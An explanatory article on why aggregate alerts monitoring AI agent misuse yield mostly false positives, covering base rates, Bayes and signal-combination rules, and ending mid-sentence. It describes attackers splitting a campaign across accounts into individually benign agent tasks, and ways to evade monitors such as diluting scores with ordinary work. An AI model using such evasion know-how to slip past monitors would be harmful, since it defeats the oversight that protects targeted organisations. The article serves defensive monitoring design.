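# False-positive rates of alerts that aggregate many individually benign AI agent actions

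## What an aggregate alert is and how its errors are counted

An aggregate alert is an alarm that a monitoring system raises on a set of actions taken together, not on any one of them. Banks use aggregate alerts to look for money laundering in a customer's payments. Companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, running commands and sending messages) use them to look for misuse that no single action reveals. The error rate of these alerts depends a good deal on what one counts.

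Much of the interest in aggregate alerts comes from an espionage operation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a coding agent, to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The agent received the work as separate technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking credentials, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

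Logan Graham, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave Congress more detail at a December 2025 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic caught the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, after one of its automated detection systems triggered a human investigation. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the operation's extent and banned accounts as they found them. The group had spread its tasks over many accounts, so the parts often seemed benign and formed a malicious pattern only "when put together".

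It is less clear who or what put them together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own account is vaguer and attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack. The most likely reading is that software raised one alarm and people then linked the sessions and accounts by hand, which would mean that much of the aggregation came after the alert. Anthropic did not publish how many benign accounts the same system flagged in those weeks. The method of attack has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the same operating model among every class of actor its investigators looked into, from state services to lone individuals.

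### What a monitor reads

An action is one step by an agent, such as a tool call, a command or a message. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions and their results in one session. An entity is whatever the monitor groups actions under, such as a user account, a bank customer or a payment card. A campaign is one harmful project that somebody carries out over several sessions or accounts.

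Software can read actions, traces and accounts from its logs, but a person has to infer that they form a campaign. MITRE, an organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, lists the 2025 espionage operation as a single campaign, although it involved many accounts and some 30 targets. Other cases are less clear. Anthropic describes several clusters of data theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective. The affiliates seemed to have their own tools and routines, but the investigators counted the clusters as one operation because they shared approaches and objectives. Another analyst might have counted several. Enforcement figures are given in accounts, which avoids this problem. Anthropic reports 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this number cannot be converted into a number of campaigns.

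### From actions to an alert

An aggregate alert has five stages: a monitor groups actions, scores them, combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold, and then a person or a second system reviews whatever crossed it. Two designs show how much these stages can vary. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system Anthropic built for "computer use", the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Brown and colleagues built an experimental monitor and ran it on simulated traffic.

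How actions are grouped determines what an aggregate alert can find. Sumers and colleagues usually group by user, while Brown and colleagues group by content. Brown and colleagues' monitor converts each request, with the conversation so far, into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together). It then adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is near enough. A cluster can therefore contain requests from accounts with no visible connection, which matters when a campaign uses several such accounts.

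To score requests, Brown and colleagues have a language model rate how suspicious each one is, from 0 to 1. Sumers and colleagues object that a single number discards the details that would reveal a pattern. Their system instead summarizes each interaction, compressing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) into a few hundred. It does this before grouping anything, though the order of the first two stages is a matter of convenience.

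The next stage combines the evidence. The clustering monitor removes duplicates and adds up the *k* highest request scores in a cluster. In the summarising system, a language model reads hundreds of summaries at once and writes a report on the user's overall activity, citing representative interactions.

Then comes the threshold, the score at which an alert fires. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give an exact definition for a single trace. If the monitor assigns suspicion score σ<sub>t</sub> at message *t*, and the threshold is θ, the first flag falls at

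t*(θ) = min { t : σ<sub>t</sub> ≥ θ },

and at infinity if no score ever reaches θ. A lower threshold catches more harmful traces and more benign ones. Developers normally choose it with a calibration set, meaning past sets of actions with known labels, and with an eye on the alert budget, the number of alerts that reviewers can examine in a given period. Brown and colleagues tune theirs on held-out data and add a second condition, that at least *k* earlier requests in the cluster exceed a minimum score. Sumers and colleagues have no numerical threshold. Their model assigns each report to a tier of harm, and the tier determines which reports go to a person.

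The two systems differ most in how they review alerts. At Anthropic, a reviewer reads the report on the user and, if it seems to indicate a violation, then reads the cited prompts and a random sample of the others. In the clustering monitor, a second language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious related ones and allows or refuses it. A single request with a high score can also reach this model without any build-up in its cluster. Brown and colleagues count a false positive only when a benign conversation ends in a refusal. If a benign cluster crosses the threshold but the second model allows the request, the review uses computing time but does not count toward their error rate. Counting at the threshold would have given the same monitor an equal or higher false-positive rate, so a quoted rate means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured before or after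 review.

### Four rates from one table

Suppose a monitor examines 10,010 accounts over one month, and 10 of them are harmful. These counts are invented, and the rates that follow are calculated from them, not measured.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign accounts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All accounts | 108 | 9,902 | 10,010 |

The base rate is the share of examined sets that are harmful (here 10 of 10,010 accounts, or about 0.1%). Recall is the share of harmful sets that trigger an alert (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign sets that trigger an alert (100 of 10,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful sets (8 of 108, or 7.4%).

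Therefore, 92.6% of the alerts are false. People often call this share the "false-positive rate" too, because both numbers have the same 100 accounts in the numerator. The false-positive rate divides them by the number of benign accounts, giving an innocent user's chance of a wrongful alert, while the share of false alerts divides them by the number of alerts, giving the fraction of a reviewer's daily work that will lead nowhere. Statisticians call this second number the false discovery proportion, which equals one minus precision. With 100 harmful accounts instead of 10 and the same monitor, the false-positive rate would stay at 1% but the share of false alerts would fall to 56% (arithmetic), because precision depends on how rare harm is.

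A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is in a harmful set than in a benign one, and it does not depend on the base rate. In the table, an alert is 80 times more probable for a harmful account than for a benign one (80% divided by 1%). Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the proportion of harmful traces, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real use. They report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead.

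Some of these rates are much easier to measure in practice than others. A company that reviews all of its alerts can calculate precision from the outcomes, as long as the reviewers judge correctly. It can estimate the false-positive rate nearly as well by dividing the number of false alerts by the total number of accounts, since almost every account is benign. To calculate recall, it would also need to know about the two harmful accounts that triggered no alert, which no reviewer has seen. Sumers and colleagues checked the precision and recall of their user-level classifications against the reviewers' judgement but did not publish the figures. Recall measured this way can cover only users whom somebody examined.

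### The same alerts in different units

Suppose the same monitor runs for three months and raises 100 false alerts each month. Every benign account runs 20 sessions a month, every session contains 50 actions, and no account receives more than one alert a month. Each alert fires at one action in one session. These figures are also invented, and the rates are calculated from them.

| Unit | Benign units examined | Units with a false alert | False-positive rate |
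|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 30,000,000 | 300 | 0.001% |
| Session | 600,000 | 300 | 0.05% |
| Account-month | 30,000 | 300 | 1% |
| Account, over three months | 10,000 | 100 to 300 | 1% to 3% |

An account-month is one account over one month. The last row is a range because it depends on whether the same accounts are flagged each month. If the same 100 accounts trigger the monitor every month, 1% of users ever have a false alert. If the alerts fall on accounts not flagged before, 3% do. The monthly rate is the same in both cases.

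The rates in the top row and the row for account-months differ by a factor of 1,000, although the monitor is the same. The rate per action is also rather artificial for an aggregate alert, which is a judgement on the whole set of actions and only happens to fire at the latest one. Choosing the numerator takes as much care as choosing the denominator. If an alert led to the suspension of the account for the whole month, one could reasonably count all 20 sessions as affected, and the rate per session would then be 6,000 in 600,000, or 1% again.

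Published figures show the same effect. Gizmodo reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how common the signs are, not how often an alert is wrong, but the rate is still seven times higher when counted by user than by message.

Converting a false-positive rate from one unit to another, such as from traces to accounts, requires assumptions about how errors cluster. Pramod and colleagues allow false alarms on up to 10% of benign traces. At that limit, if a benign account runs 20 sessions a month, with one trace per session and independent errors, it has about an 88% chance of receiving at least one false alarm that month (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). Independence is doubtful, since a user whose ordinary work resembles an attack will probably trigger the monitor repeatedly, while others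 never do. The true share of accounts with a false alarm would then be lower, but the per-trace rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

A campaign is harmful by definition, so there are no benign campaigns from which to calculate a false-positive rate. Brown and colleagues therefore use two units in one result. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, and they count false positives per benign conversation. This is sensible, but it gives a long campaign many chances to be caught, and readers cannot compute precision from the two rates without knowing how many conversations and campaigns there are.

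### What "individually benign" can mean

Some attacks can be built from actions that are each harmless. Brown and colleagues reproduce exercises in which an agent receives requests to list the files in a directory, display a script or extract the readable text from a file, and the answers together solve a hacking puzzle. Pramod and colleagues define the general case as a series of sub-requests that jointly achieve a harmful goal although none of them achieves it alone. If ordinary programmers issue a command as often as attackers do, its likelihood ratio is 1, and adding up the separate scores of a thousand such commands yields no evidence. An aggregate alert can then only detect relations between the commands, for example that they all concern one target or that each uses the result of the last, so it has to evaluate them jointly. Perfectly harmless pieces may be uncommon in practice, though.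 The clustering monitor relies on the pieces of an attack sharing subtle features that come from its goal, but Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still hide them.

Other actions are ambiguous because they fit an innocent purpose and a harmful one about equally well. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, who may be testing an interface or running a click farm to defraud advertisers. Telling the two apart depends on surrounding facts, such as how many clicks there are and whose pages they are on. Much of the 2025 espionage campaign was also ambiguous, since legitimate security teams use many of the same open-source tools. Days of attacks on about 30 companies and government agencies look less like routine testing, but a large security consultancy may also scan dozens of clients for weeks.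 False alerts on ambiguous actions will probably fall on such users far more than on the average account.

Finally, some actions are mildly suspicious but too common to act on. If a request is twice as probable from a harmful account as from a benign one, and one account in a thousand is harmful, then a single such request raises the probability of harm to about two in a thousand, which is too low for a company to ban the user. An aggregate alert therefore has to rely on repetition. The clustering monitor sums the *k* highest scores so that several moderate signals can trigger a review. OpenAI describes a similar problem in conversations about self-harm, where the signs of risk can be subtle and "spread across messages". An account with a thousand innocent sessions has far more opportunities to collect weak signals than one with ten, so a monitor that merely adds them up will tend to flag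 people for heavy use.

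## Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Even a monitor that corrected perfectly for heavy use would raise mostly false alerts if harmful accounts were rare enough. Suppose a hypothetical monitor examines one million accounts in a month, one in 10,000 of which is harmful, with a per-account recall of 90% and a per-account false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 90 of the 100 harmful accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alerts would be correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

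About 99% of these alerts are wrong. Mistaking the 1% false-positive rate for the share of alerts that are wrong is called the base-rate fallacy.

### The formula and its inverse

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any population. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all. The same rule is often easier to use in the form of odds:

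precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f.

Here r/f is the likelihood ratio of an alert, which is 90 for this monitor. Before any alert, the odds that an account is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by 90, to about 1 to 111. The alert is strong evidence of harm, but harm is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with.

Solving for f gives the false-positive rate that a chosen precision p requires:

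f = r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p.

To reach 50% precision, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alert for every 11,000 benign accounts, which is 111 times lower than its present rate. A precision of 10% would require about 0.08%, and 90% would require 0.001%. Better recall would not be enough, since a monitor that caught all 100 harmful accounts would still have a precision of only 1.0%. The required false-positive rates would usually be slightly lower in practice, because these figures assume recall stays at 90%, and raising the threshold to remove false alerts usually removes some true ones.

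### The argument from intrusion detection

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a few tens of workstations and one security officer, where the machines write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave, that each affects ten records. The base rate is then 20 records in a million.

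Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site produces 100,000 events a day. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 events, or one false alarm a day, 66% of alarms would be real. With 70% recall, 58% would be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson expects that nobody would pay attention to the alarm. He concludes that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector far more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

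The required rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate, and the evidence on this was thin. Axelsson found no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most people have lost faith in a device once half its alarms are false. He also calls his assumptions about the number of intrusions subjective. With 20 intrusions a day instead of two, the site could tolerate roughly ten times as many false alarms at the same precision.

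Axelsson then compared the requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to meeting the requirement, including the best signature-based detector (one that looks for known patterns of attack) in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But Axelsson used the best figure from each study, and the DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, so the systems may well have done worse in real use.

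More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found little improvement. Most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000. Erbacher calculated how many analysts such a detector would need on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks send data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would raise about 443,000 false alerts an hour. An analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

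No one would run a detector this way, and the calculation requires a separate alert for every packet, so a single misjudged download could account for thousands of alerts. Erbacher accepts that analysis by session is less of a problem, and he recommends research on filters that remove repeated alerts. He extends Axelsson's argument to alert volume. As a service grows, its precision stays the same but the number of false alerts rises, so a monitor with respectable precision can still exceed its alert budget. At a false-positive rate of 0.009%, a million benign accounts produce 90 false alerts and a billion produce 90,000 (arithmetic).

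### Why test scores hide the problem

Developers usually test monitors on sets where harm is common, because they could not otherwise collect enough harmful examples. Erbacher mentions one test set in which 40% of the samples were attacks. On such a set, the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94. If one account in 10,000 is harmful, the same monitor has a calculated F1 of 0.018.

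Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful. A monitor that never raises an alert would classify 99.99% of the accounts in the opening example correctly, while the working monitor classifies 99.0% correctly (arithmetic). Erbacher objects that accuracy gives a correctly ignored packet, which has no value, the same weight as a detected attack.

An ROC curve does not depend on the base rate. It plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Developers often summarize it as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful set scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. But AUC averages over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, and a monitor for rare harm has to operate in a tiny part of that range.

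AUC can mislead when harm is rare, as two hypothetical monitors show. The first catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, then catches everything, which gives it an AUC of 0.99. The second catches 60% of harmful accounts with no false alerts and ranks the rest at random, which gives it an AUC of 0.80. If one account in 10,000 is harmful, the first monitor's precision can never exceed 1%, while the second can catch most of the harmful accounts with 100% precision. Axelsson had a milder form of this problem when he plotted his ROC curves, and had to cut the horizontal axis at 5% in one diagram and at 0.01% in another to make the relevant region visible.

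Erbacher asks researchers to publish raw counts and sample sizes along with precision, recall and the false-positive rate. He also asks for F1, which helps little unless the test set has a realistic base rate. It would be better to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, as Pramod and colleagues do, and then calculate precision for several stated base rates. The fixed rate has to be low. Pramod and colleagues allow false alerts on up to 10% of benign traces. By simple arithmetic, precision at that limit could not exceed about 0.1% if one trace in 10,000 were harmful.

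It also takes a lot of benign data to show that a false-positive rate is low. If a monitor raises no false alerts on n independent benign sets, one can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 0.009% therefore takes more than 33,000 benign sets with no false alerts. A test on a few hundred benign traces cannot distinguish a usable monitor from one whose alerts are nearly all wrong.

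### What grouping changes

The base rate depends on what the monitor examines. Axelsson calls the size of an event an unresolved problem and says that different detectors and intrusions may need different units. If his site has 24 users and the two daily intrusions occur under different users' accounts, a monitor that examines each user's whole day has a base rate of 2 in 24, or 8%, instead of 2 in 100,000. With 70% recall, it could reach 50% precision while flagging 6.4% of benign user-days. To match that recall and precision, a monitor of single events could flag only 0.0014% of benign events (arithmetic).

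Both rates allow the same 1.4 false alarms a day, although the rate per set looks much less strict. A user's day contains about 4,000 events, any of which might look suspicious by accident, so the false-alarm rate per set will normally rise along with the base rate. Grouping therefore improves precision only if the combined evidence distinguishes harmful sets from benign ones better than single events do.

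### When a low precision is worth paying for

A precision of 1% is not always too low. Suppose that a flagged account has a probability q of being harmful, that reviewing it costs c, and that finding a harmful account averts damage worth B. A review is then worth its cost on average if

q × B > c.

In the opening example q is 0.9%. If each review costs $20, an invented figure that includes the nuisance to users, the company spends about $2,240 for each harmful account it finds. That is worth spending to find an account preparing an attack on a hospital, but probably not to find one sending spam.

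Using the average precision for q would set the threshold too low, because accounts that barely cross the threshold are less likely to be harmful than those with very high scores. If the average alert is only just worth the cost of its review, reviewing the weakest alerts loses money. The company should lower the threshold only until q × B equals c for the next account it would flag.

Acting on an alert without review calls for a stricter test, because the mistake falls on a benign user. If a wrongful ban costs W and leaving a harmful account alone costs M, banning is the better choice when

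q / (1 − q) > W / M.

A company that banned every account flagged in the example would ban 111 benign users for each harmful one. This would be justified only if missing one harmful account did more damage than 111 wrongful bans. An alert that is far too weak to justify a ban can still justify a review.

Another option is to wait before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. However, an attacker can do damage during the wait.

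Anthropic faced this trade-off when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It kept the harm from each error fairly low by sending blocked queries to a less capable model and letting users keep their accounts. In August 2026 the company retrained its classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. It says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful content, but it published neither recall nor a false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new version misses more than the old one. These classifiers judge requests and outputs, so the case illustrates the consequences of errors but does not establish the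 error rates of aggregate alerts.

### How rare is harmful agent use?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows the base rate, and the companies may not know it either. The largest published figures are counts of banned accounts. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (2025 edition), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

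These numbers cannot serve as a base rate. The denominator is missing because Anthropic does not publish how many accounts it examined. The numerator mixes harmful use with breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. The count also rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Changes in enforcement or waves of mass registration seem likelier explanations than a similar rise in harmful use, though Anthropic gives no breakdown that would confirm this.

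Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, which works out to about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans in that period. The 0.4% figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of wrongful bans, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans and many wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

Counts of serious misuse are much smaller. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the source for the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned for cyber misuse within a year. They are only a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned, because the researchers chose accounts whose malicious activity they could describe in enough detail. Some 80% of the actors behind them had misused Claude Code, so the sample is largely about agents. The 832 accounts amount to less than 0.06%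 of the accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone (calculated from the two counts). The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the base rate could vary by a factor of hundreds or more depending on what counts as harm.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses a different unit, networks. It reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024, but doesn't give the total number of accounts or sessions needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI's February 2026 report presents case studies, as does Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". All of these figures exclude misuse that the companies failed to detect.

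The share of activity that a monitor flags is an upper limit on the share that it correctly flags as harmful, which could be far smaller. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello'*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the safety classifiers of Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught every one, a trigger rate of 5% would mean a precision of 0.2% (0.01% ÷ 5%).

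A company could estimate its base rate by reviewing accounts at random, but when harm is rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can distort the estimate. If one account in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three. Reviewers who wrongly judged even 1 in 1,000 benign accounts to be harmful would add about 30 false cases to those three, making the estimate about 11 times the true rate.

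A tenfold uncertainty in either direction is therefore quite realistic. The table below shows its effect on one million accounts, at the 90% recall used throughout. All the figures are calculated.

| Base rate (accounts) | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
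| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 9 | 90 | 9% |

When most alerts are false, precision is almost proportional to the base rate, but the number of alerts barely changes with it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers face between 10,000 and 10,900 alerts whichever base rate is correct, so a company can plan its staffing without knowing how common harm is. However, it cannot predict whether those reviews will find 900 harmful accounts or nine. At $20 a review, finding each harmful account could cost anywhere from about $240 to about $22,000.

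## How combining many weak signals changes the false-alarm rate

A monitor that scores single actions makes hundreds or thousands of judgements about each account. How it combines them often affects a benign account's chance of a false alert more than the accuracy of each judgement does, and can change that chance from 1% to 0.009%.

### Counting flags

The simplest rules count flags, meaning actions whose individual score passes a threshold. Under an "any flag" rule, one flag is enough for an alert. If each benign action has a probability p of a false flag, independently of the others, a benign trace of n actions triggers an alert with probability

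1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of benign actions (p) and a trace contains 1,000 actions (n). The formula gives a false-positive rate of 63% per trace, so the monitor would wrongly flag most benign traces of this length. To lower this rate to 0.009%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only one benign action in 11 million.

An obvious remedy is to require k or more flags. The number of false flags in a benign trace follows almost exactly a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, so the false-positive rate becomes

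1 − Σ<sub>j&lt;k</sub> e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>j</sup> / j!.

Here λ is 1, and requiring five flags instead of one cuts the false-alarm rate from 63% to 0.37% of benign traces. It also lowers recall. If the monitor flags 0.5% of the actions in harmful traces, five times the benign rate, the any-flag rule catches 99% of those traces and the five-flag rule catches 56%. The five-flag rule is still much better, because it raises the likelihood ratio of an alert from 1.6 to about 150. However, it fails when an attack contains only one or two incriminating actions, and its performance depends heavily on flags being independent.

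### Why benign flags come in clusters

That assumption is usually wrong, because false flags tend to fall repeatedly on the same users. The number of flags therefore varies more from trace to trace than a Poisson distribution allows. A common model for such counts is the negative binomial distribution, where each user has their own flag rate and the flags are independent only once that rate is known.

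If the average stays at one flag per trace but the variance is 3 instead of 1, about 4.9% of benign traces reach five flags, more than 13 times the 0.37% rate under independence. The likelihood ratio of an alert falls from about 150 to 11. Roughly 60% of the false alerts would come from the 5% of benign users with the highest personal rates. The monitor would have to require eleven flags to bring the false-alarm rate back below 0.37%.

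The any-flag rule's false-positive rate falls under the same change, from 63% to 42%, because the flags are concentrated in fewer traces. A developer who looked only at the average number of flags or the share of traces with any flag would see no cause for concern. Looking at pairs of actions would not help much either. If every two actions in a trace of n actions have correlation ρ, the variance of the flag count grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so with 1,000 actions a correlation of 0.002 is enough to triple it. Developers cannot derive the false-positive rate for whole traces from the rate per action, so they have to measure it on whole benign traces from many different users.

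Real computers produce clusters of this kind. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran five intrusion detectors on logs from customers of two security services. These detectors are "provenance-based": they link processes, files and network connections into a graph of what caused what, and flag the parts that look unusual. On one computer whose normal activity changed from day to day, three of the five each flagged more than 23% of the benign items, with no attack under way. For two of the detectors, about half of these errors came from rare but harmless activity. A single Windows process ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and the detectors flagged the scripts. A rule that counts flags would count this one piece of evidence more than 2,000 times.

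Xiao and colleagues then grouped similar processes and treated the frequent ones as false alarms. For one detector, this lowered the false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10% of processes. The filter would presumably also dismiss an attacker's step as a false alarm if the attacker repeated it often enough.

### Maximum, mean and top scores

A monitor can also combine the scores s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub> themselves. The maximum rule raises an alert when

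max(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>) ≥ θ.

This is the any-flag rule with θ as the flag threshold, so it has the same false-positive rate. It preserves a single strong signal, but each additional action adds another chance of a false alarm.

Many provenance-based detectors set the alert threshold θ at the highest score seen in a benign validation period. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that the amount of validation data then determines the false-alarm rate. If new benign scores follow the same distribution as N validation scores, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding them all. When they used only part of the validation data for one detector, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and test scores were unchanged. The detectors also score each item by its highest value over time, so a threshold fitted to a short period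 may be too low for a longer one.

The mean, (1/n)Σs<sub>i</sub>, does not grow with trace length, but it dilutes sparse evidence. Ten actions that score 1 give a mean of 0.01 when mixed with 990 that score 0, and 0.001 when mixed with 9,990. An attacker can therefore lower the mean by doing ordinary work in the same account.

The clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues adds up the k highest scores, a compromise between taking the maximum (k = 1) and summing all n scores (k = n). Extra benign actions cannot lower this sum, and it grows slowly with trace length. If benign scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the five highest add up to about 31 on average in a trace of 1,000 actions and about 42 in a trace of 10,000, while the full sum rises from 1,000 to 10,000 (arithmetic). However, one odd but harmless command can fill all k places if the agent repeats it, which is a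 good reason to remove duplicates first. Choosing k also requires guessing how many incriminating actions an attack will contain.

### Adding up evidence

Probability theory recommends a particular sum when actions are independent. For each action a<sub>i</sub>, the monitor takes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and adds up the results:

Λ = Σ ln [ P(a<sub>i</sub> | harmful) / P(a<sub>i</sub> | benign) ].

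Adding Λ to the log prior odds of harm gives the log odds after seeing the trace. With natural logarithms, Λ is measured in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

If one trace in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 9,999, and reaching even odds takes ln 9,999, or about 9.2 nats of evidence. An action that is 5% more probable in a harmful trace than in a benign one adds about 0.05 nats, so reaching even odds takes about 184 such actions, all independent. Reaching a 90% probability of harm takes 11.4 nats, or 228 actions. If the true base rate is ten times lower than assumed, both thresholds rise by 2.3 nats, or 46 actions.

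The estimate of 184 actions is optimistic because it treats 0.05 nats as a fixed amount per action. If 0.05 is only an average, with some actions giving evidence of harm and others of innocence, about half of harmful traces will still be below 9.2 nats after 184 actions. Using a normal approximation for many small contributions, it would take about 330 actions for 90% of harmful traces to exceed that total.

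Dependence lengthens this further, because an action that mostly repeats what earlier ones revealed adds little. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation ρ, n actions carry as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.002, reaching even odds takes about 290 actions instead of 184. With 0.005 it takes about 2,300. With 0.01 it never happens, since even an endless trace is worth no more than 100 independent actions, or 5 nats. A monitor that ignored the correlation would go on adding 0.05 nats per action and would report even odds after 184 actions regardless.

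Looking for different kinds of evidence is therefore usually better than looking for more of the same kind. Four independent facts provide as much evidence as the 184 weak actions if each fact is ten times as probable in a harmful trace as in a benign one.

Actions that are more typical of benign users lower the log-likelihood sum, so a long innocent trace tends to move away from the alert threshold. This is a large advantage over a sum of suspicion scores, though an attacker can exploit it by adding such actions. Estimating the probabilities for harmful traces is a larger practical difficulty. If an action makes up 1% of benign activity and 1.05% of harmful activity, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 160,000 actions from known harmful traces. Few developers are likely to have that many, and a sum of badly estimated ratios can be worse than a simple count.

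### Long traces and heavy users

Exposure is the number of chances that a trace or an account has to trigger an alert. The table shows the calculated share of benign traces that trigger three of the rules when 0.1% of benign actions are falsely flagged. "Varied users" have personal flag rates that differ as in the negative binomial example.

| Rule | Benign flags | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
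|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | Independent | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Any flag | Varied users | 8.7% | 42% | 78% |
| Five or more flags | Independent | under 0.001% | 0.37% | 97% |
| Five or more flags | Varied users | 0.003% | 4.9% | 50% |
| At least 0.5% of actions flagged | Independent | 9.5% | 0.37% | under 0.001% |
| At least 0.5% of actions flagged | Varied users | 8.7% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

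A fixed number of flags works only for traces of about the length on which the developer tuned it. A fixed share, which is a form of averaging, has the opposite problem. Short traces cause most of the false alerts, because a single flag in a trace of 100 actions already exceeds 0.5%. Averaging over a longer trace removes only the variation due to chance. The differences between users remain, so the bottom row never falls below about 2.5%, however long the traces become.

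Checking a running score after every action further raises the risk of false alarms for heavy users, since each check is another chance to trigger an alert. Comparing each trace with benign traces of similar length is a reasonable correction if the calibration set contains enough long traces.

Lim, Tae and colleagues (2027), in *TRACK*, tested both exposure and dilution on five sets of financial transactions, one from a real interbank network. They trained models to recognise accounts involved in money laundering or other illicit transfers. Four of these models received the same transaction features but combined them differently. Two used averages, one taken before a neural network processed the transactions and one after. A third used the highest score of any single transaction. TRACK, their own design, converts each transaction into a list of numbers, takes the maximum at each position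 in the list and scores the result, so several transactions can contribute to one decision.

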